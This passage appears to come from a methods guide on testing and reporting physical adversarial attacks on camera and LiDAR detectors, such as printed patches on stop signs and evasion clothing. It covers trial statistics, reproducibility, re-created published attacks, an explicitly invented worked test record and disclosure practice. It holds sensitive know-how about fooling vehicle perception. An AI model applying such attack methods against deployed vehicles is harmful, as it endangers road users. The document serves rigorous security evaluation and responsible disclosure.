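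It makes sense to choose conditions by simulation and check a sample of them in physical trials. Suppose a tester simulates a patch at 8 distances and 9 angles, or 72 conditions. Before the first physical trial, the tester randomly picks four conditions where the simulator predicts frequent success, four near the edge of the envelope and four where it predicts failure. The predicted failures are essential because testing only predicted successes would never reveal conditions where the attack works despite a predicted failure. The same control objects should appear in both the simulated and physical tests.

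Ten independent trials per condition will detect only large errors in the simulator's predictions. If the simulator predicts 80% and the patch succeeds in three of ten trials, the exact 95% interval is 7% to 65%, so the prediction is probably wrong. If it succeeds in six of ten, the interval is 26% to 88%, and the prediction could still be right. With 12 conditions, one interval that narrowly excludes the prediction could also be due to chance. Ten trials are far too few for weak attacks, as the trial of the decal with a simulated success rate of 12.1% showed.

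The tester should publish the simulated and physical rates for all 12 conditions, with the number of trials, and say where they disagree. The checks from the desert experiment can help find the cause. If the patch works when pasted into the physical footage at the print's true size, the scene and the size are probably not the cause, and the tester can look at the printing, light and camera. If the pasted patch also fails, a better print is unlikely to help. A tester who then corrects the simulator needs to check it on conditions that weren't used to correct it.

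## Reporting a test so that others can repeat it

When two laboratories get very different success rates with the same patch, they need detailed records from both tests to find out why.

The computing society ACM awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, and it distinguishes between repeatability, reproducibility and replicability. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* covers repeatability, and ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives the current meanings of reproducibility and replicability. The examples in the table apply all three terms to patches.

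| Kind | Team | Setup | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same | Same | The team remounts the patch the next day and runs the trials again |
| Reproducibility | Different | Same | Another laboratory follows the protocol with the same patch, camera model and software |
| Replicability | Different | Different | Another laboratory tests the same claim with its own rig, camera and materials |

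ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020 but left existing badges unchanged, which can cause confusion with older papers. A "replicated" badge from before mid-May 2020 means that another team used the same setup.

"The same patch" is also ambiguous in a physical test. If the second laboratory uses the original print, it checks only the capture and the device. If it prints the patch again from the file, it also checks the printing, and if it designs a new pattern by the published method, it checks the method as well. A team that repeats a test should report which of these it did.

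ACM's definitions require agreement "with stated precision", which matters when trials are few. Suppose one team records 16 failures in 20 independent trials and another records 12 in 20. If both laboratories had the same true failure rate, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time, so the second result doesn't contradict the first.

### What published tests leave out

In *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), Albert, Delano and colleagues examined seven papers on hats, clothing, patches and eyewear meant to defeat person detection or face recognition. One paper had ten participants, two had five, one had three, two had one, and the seventh didn't give a number. Four reported nothing about the participants' age, gender or race. When the team wrote to researchers for details, they found that many had tested the attack on themselves, friends or colleagues.

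Samples this small provide little evidence about other people. If an attack works for all five participants, and they are a random sample of the people who might use it, the exact 95% interval for the share of people it works for starts at 48%. With one participant, it starts at 2.5%. Testing in more places doesn't narrow this interval. Albert and colleagues count a single participant in the invisibility-cloak study, despite its variety of settings.

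They also found that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or how the clothes hung. They couldn't tell from one paper, on a printed patch that hides people from detectors, who took part in the physical test or how the researchers controlled it. The paper still suggested that security systems with similar detectors might be vulnerable.

The seven papers are not a representative sample, because Albert and colleagues paid particular attention to work with wide press coverage and left out attacks on objects such as stop signs. Their critique shows that prominent papers omitted basic details, but it does not show how common such omissions were. The omissions matter in practice because advocates had approached several of the reviewers about using such attacks in dangerous situations. Someone who relies on a patterned shirt to avoid identification needs to know whether it has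 ever worked on a person of their build.

Albert and colleagues recommend more varied participants, enough detail for others to repeat the test, and stricter journal and conference rules on stating limitations. They add that failed attacks may be unpublishable. If so, published success rates are too high on average, even if every paper reports its own trials accurately.

Other reviews list different omissions. According to *AdvScene*, most studies of physical attacks report results for only a few viewpoints or distances. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) reviews a neighbouring field, attacks that extract secrets from traces that programs leave in a processor's hardware. The flaws it lists include missing software versions, sample numbers and definitions of the error rate. It also warns that releasing the code is not enough, because other people may have to adapt many parts of it before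 the attack runs. A printed patch depends on even more details, most of them outside the code.

### Re-creating published attacks

Wang and colleagues had to re-create the three attacks before testing altered signs on four commercial cars, because none of the original teams had released its code. They followed the papers closely and consulted all three teams. They then measured each attack on the same model and at the same distances as the original paper.

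| Attack | Reported success | Re-created success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 63.5% | 60.5% | −3.0 points |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | +24.0 points |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | −0.1 points |

Two of the three rates match well. Wang and colleagues think the discrepancies most likely come from differences in the attack design settings and in the real-world images used to prepare the patterns. They don't report the number of trials behind these rates, so some of the 24-point gap could also be due to chance.

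The comparison makes it less likely that the attacks failed on the cars because they were poorly re-created. But it measures success only on the model each pattern was designed for. Two patterns can each fool that model 60% of the time and still differ widely in how often they fool a car's detector.

The FTE paper reported success against a commercial car without naming the model, so others can't check the result. Wang and colleagues' version of FTE had no effect on any of the four cars they tested. A more vulnerable car or a better pattern may explain the original success. Wang and colleagues also learned from the authors that each attack was tried only once in both earlier tests on commercial cars.

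Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, studied how much of an attack they could reproduce from its paper and code. They chose GRAPHITE, a method for designing patches for road signs, because it was relatively well documented. The GRAPHITE paper still omitted several settings, which they found only as default values in the code. They also had to fix faults in the code.

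They wrote their own version and measured how often the attack still worked when a computer randomly distorted the picture of the sign.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Published result | 77.53% |
| Their version, same kinds of distortion | 75.37% |
| Their version, no distortion | 68.44% |
| Their version, other distortions | 54.97% |

The second row is a good match, though not a fully independent replication in ACM's sense, because they took the missing settings from the original code. The last row is more worrying because changing the distortions lowered the rate by 20 points, which suggests that the attack was partly tuned to the original ones. In another digital test, the rate fell from 70% to between 7% and 18% when they combined a slight rotation of the patch with changes in hue, brightness, saturation and perspective.

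In the laboratory, the researchers stuck paper patches on a real European stop sign and photographed it. A small change in the camera's angle and direction could change the outcome. They found no reliable way to produce working patches and blame printing and placement, which papers rarely describe well. They report these trials only qualitatively, without a success rate.

They conclude that such attacks are not easy to carry out on real roads without a large investment of resources and knowledge. That is plausible for this attack, but one team's failure in limited time is weak evidence that a determined attacker would fail too. It is stronger evidence that the documentation was inadequate, since specialists who had the code still couldn't get the physical part to work reliably.

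The same gap affected the benchmark of photographed prints, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, whose printing and capture steps were not fully public.

### Errors that give believable numbers

A complete description doesn't help if the values in it are wrong. While building their physical test, Shrestha and colleagues found four software errors that each gave a plausible but incorrect value without any warning.

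| Error | What it could distort | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| The software chose the wrong method for calculating the camera's position from three markers | Distance and viewing angle | Measure one position with a tape |
| It failed to read the lens data in the photograph's file and used an assumed field of view | Every distance calculated from the image | Photograph a 1 m rule at a known distance |
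| It took the decal's size from a configuration file | The size of the print and its share of the vehicle | Measure the print |
| Its default settings for finding markers didn't work at the marker size the procedure called for | Camera positions | Test the finished markers at the furthest distance |

The second kind of error can be large. Suppose a camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and its true field of view is 70°, which gives a focal length of 914 pixels. If the software uses 84° instead, its focal length will be 711 pixels, and it will place an object 20 m away at 20 × 711 / 914 = 15.6 m. Every other distance will also be 22% too short, and the error is easy to miss because 15.6 m is a plausible distance.

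Independent measurements are the best protection. The team calculated distances from the model vehicle's known length only because its marker frame had failed. If the team had used both methods from the start, it would have noticed the problem as soon as the two distances disagreed.

An error can also make a model look robust. Shrestha and colleagues' first attack designed specifically for the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the unoptimised control. The optimisation had failed, and a corrected attack reached 5.9%. A test that finds no effect should therefore include evidence that the attack works somewhere, such as on the original model.

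The team also discloses that an earlier version of the paper compared two patches as if they differed only in colour, although they differed in several other settings too. That version also scored different runs on different subsets of the images. The team replaced the comparison and rescored almost everything on the full set. Readers who know the earlier figures need this history to understand why the figures changed.

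### Separating the test from the device

Some details of a test describe the attack and others the machine under test. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to define the attack without reference to a particular device. They attack LiDAR-based detection with solid objects placed on a car's roof. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and records the scene as a cloud of points.

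One study describes a test by the object's shape, its position and orientation, a rule for whether it can be built, a function that adds it to the point cloud, and the detector. Others can then change one part and keep the rest. A control, for example, changes only the shape, and the study included a plain sphere as one. In the study's simulator, the sphere reduced the precision of two of the five detectors more than any of the optimised objects did.

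LiDAR sensors also record how strongly a surface reflects the laser, and these values differ between sensor models. To keep the framework independent of hardware, Cheng and colleagues set them all to zero. This makes results easier to compare, but it removes one way a real object could behave differently on a real sensor.

The paper's formal protocol covers only datasets and simulation. It leaves out real-world tests because they are costly and complex and lack standard setups, though the paper does include one small demonstration with a 3D-printed object on a small car. The paper concludes that simulation can be an effective proxy for physical feasibility, but one demonstration without a success rate is too little evidence for that conclusion.

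*LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) packages its evaluation tools in containers, which hold a program together with the libraries it needs, so other researchers don't have to rebuild the software environment. Containers would also help with camera tests, but they can't preserve physical equipment and materials such as lenses, lamps and vinyl sheets.

It makes sense to record a patch test in two parts. The first describes the scene in physical units, including the patch's width, its distance and angle from the camera, and the light falling on it. The second describes what one device produced from that scene, including the patch's width in pixels at the model's input. A laboratory with a different camera can reproduce the first part exactly and compare its own measurements with the second.

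### A record from plan to release

The record should start before the first trial and grow in this order:

1. Write a plan with the question, the definition of failure, the number of trials, the exclusion rules and the analysis. Deposit a dated copy with someone outside the team, who can confirm later that it hasn't changed.
2. State the threat model, meaning what the attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve.
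3. Give every printed copy an identifier, and keep its file, measurements and colour strip.
4. Record the geometry, light and camera settings for each trial.
5. Read the software versions from the device itself on the day, because an automatic update can make the purchase documents or configuration file wrong.
6. Describe the controls in as much detail as the patch.
7. Generate the random run order, and note the order the team actually followed.
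8. Log every trial on its own row, including failures and void runs.
9. Keep the code that turns this log into the published figures, and ask someone outside the team to run it on another computer.
10. List every departure from the plan, with its date and whether the team already knew the results.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, provides terms for describing the threat model. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. The taxonomy is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to keep a record like this one. A laboratory working for a carmaker should check separately what ISO/SAE 21434, on vehicle cybersecurity, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI and vehicle safety, require of its client.

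The results should include counts and confidence intervals even when every trial has the same outcome. Wang and colleagues write that they could not calculate statistical significance for each combination of car and altered sign because the three runs never differed. An exact interval can still be calculated in that case. For no successes in three independent runs, the 95% interval is 0% to 71%.

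### The record for an invented test

The robot car, the test and all the figures below are invented. The car is about 30 cm long and should stop at a line in front of a small stop sign.

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Deposited on 2 March, a week before the first run |
| Question | Does the optimised sticker make the car cross the line more often than an unoptimised one? |
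| Threat model | The attacker has the 32-bit detector, can add one sticker that covers 20% of the sign, and wants the car not to stop |
| Objects | A 10 cm sign, either bare or with an optimised, patterned or plain grey sticker; copies A, B and C of each sticker, from separate print sessions |
| Capture | Fixed focus, automatic exposure, 380 to 420 lux at the sign; at the model's input, the sign is 15 pixels wide from 4 m and 60 from 1 m |
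| Device | Camera firmware 1.4; 8-bit detector with its file identifier; confidence threshold 0.5; tracker settings |
| Approach | Starts 4 m away at 0.5 m/s; the line is 0.5 m before the sign, and the car needs 0.25 m to stop |
| Order | 24 blocks over four days; each block has one run with each of the four objects, in random order |
| Failure | The front wheels cross the line |
| Exclusions | Repeat any run with light or speed outside the limits, whatever its outcome; count a block only if the car stops for the bare sign |

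The log has one row for each run. Block 17, which used copy C of each sticker, was the most troublesome.

| Run | Object | Light | Sign recognised at | Outcome | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Patterned sticker | 402 lux | 2.1 m | Stopped | |
| 66 | Optimised sticker | 262 lux | Never | Crossed the line | Void: a lamp failed |
| 67 | Bare sign | 405 lux | 0.6 m | Crossed the line | Block fails the clean check |
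| 68 | Grey sticker | 401 lux | 2.0 m | Stopped | |
| 69 | Optimised sticker | 399 lux | Never | Crossed the line | Repeat of run 66 |

In run 67, the car recognised the bare sign only when it was less than 0.75 m away, which was too close to stop in time. The whole block therefore fails the clean check and doesn't count towards the main result, but all five rows stay in the published log.

In the other 23 blocks, the car crossed the line 14 times with the optimised sticker (61%, exact 95% interval 39% to 80%), four times with the patterned one (17%, 5% to 39%) and twice with the grey one. Net attack success against the patterned control is 43 percentage points. Including block 17 would raise it to 46.

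The comparison within blocks supports the view that the optimised sticker is more harmful than the patterned one. In 11 blocks only the optimised sticker caused a failure, and in one block only the patterned sticker did. If the two were equally harmful, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time.

The results for each copy change the conclusion, however. Copy A caused failures in seven of eight blocks and copy B in six of eight, but copy C in only one of seven. The colours of copy C's test strip differed from the other two by a ΔE₀₀ of 9, while A and B differed by less than 2. The record therefore shows only that two copies usually kept this car from stopping indoors at 0.5 m/s. The interval of 39% to 80% is too narrow for new prints of the same design, because it was calculated as if the runs were independent, when the results clearly depend on the copy.

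The two deviations listed are the failed lamp in run 66 and a corner of copy A that peeled on the fourth day, which the team pressed down before block 20. If another laboratory prints the file and finds that the car almost always stops, it can compare its colour strip with copy C's before concluding that the original result was wrong.

### What to publish and what to hold back

A team can usually publish the protocol, controls, run order, log and analysis code straight away, because they let readers check the result and give an attacker little help. A pattern that works on a product in use could help an attacker more, especially together with the product's software version and the conditions in which it fails. The team should send these details to the manufacturer first, give it time to respond and agree on a publication date.

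Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars. Their paper shows small pictures of the altered signs but, by agreement with the companies, lists five possible models without saying which four the team tested or which results belong to which. This protects the companies to some extent, but another team that wants to check the result for the one vulnerable car might have to test all five models. Even then, they may not be able to tell whether the original result was correct if the manufacturer has since updated the software.

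Shrestha and colleagues released all their material, including every optimised patch with its settings, the printer measurements, the physical photographs and the outcome of each case. Full release seems reasonable here, since they tested research models and no commercial product. It also lets others recalculate the results with different thresholds or controls.

If a team withholds the patch, others can still check the arithmetic and the protocol, but they can't reproduce the main result with the original patch. They have to design their own pattern, and the SIB re-creation shows that this can change the success rate by 24 points. If they get a low rate, they can't tell whether the original claim was wrong or their pattern was weaker.

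A team that withholds its patch file can give it to vetted researchers under a written agreement, or lend a numbered print to a second laboratory that runs the protocol before publication. Someone could still copy the pattern by scanning the print, so the agreement has to cover scans too. The team can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. When the file becomes public, readers can check it against the hash to confirm that it is the one the team tested.

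It also helps to release a second patch, designed for a freely available model, with its measured success rate. A laboratory that can't match that rate probably has a problem with its printing, light or camera, and can find the problem without access to the sensitive patch.

If someone discovers a wrong distance or a mislabelled run after a patch test is released, the testers should record the correction with the release. The publication page for NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), for example, records a corrected file in April 2025 and an error found on one page that June. The testers should also keep the old version available.

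### Participants and test sites

Albert and colleagues found that none of the seven papers they examined discussed consent or ethics board approval. They suggest that the researchers may not have thought of themselves or their friends as study participants. Only one paper discussed possible harm. Its researchers pointed infrared lights at people's faces and recruited few volunteers because of the medical risk.

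A test with people should have ethics review before the team starts recruiting. The consent form should state what the cameras record, who will see the images, whether the team will publish them and how long it will keep them. It should also state when participants can no longer fully withdraw, because the team can't delete copies of a video that others have downloaded. Students and junior colleagues need a way to refuse without telling their supervisor.

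Protecting participants' privacy can make a test harder to repeat. Albert and colleagues want tests to include more people from groups under heavy surveillance, but publishing detailed records and face images could expose those people. They acknowledge that researchers without experience of such work could cause harm. One compromise is to publish each trial's outcome with broad categories for height and build, and to share the video only with approved researchers. Even a broad category may identify someone if they are the only person in it.

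The site record should state who could have entered or seen the test area, who could stop the machine, and what speed limits applied to it. Wang and colleagues tested on a parking roof and kept the altered signs out of sight of public roads. Shrestha and colleagues avoided most of these risks by using model vehicles on private property. Teams that work outdoors should also delete footage of passers-by who haven't agreed to appear, and count the altered signs before and after each session to make sure none are left behind.
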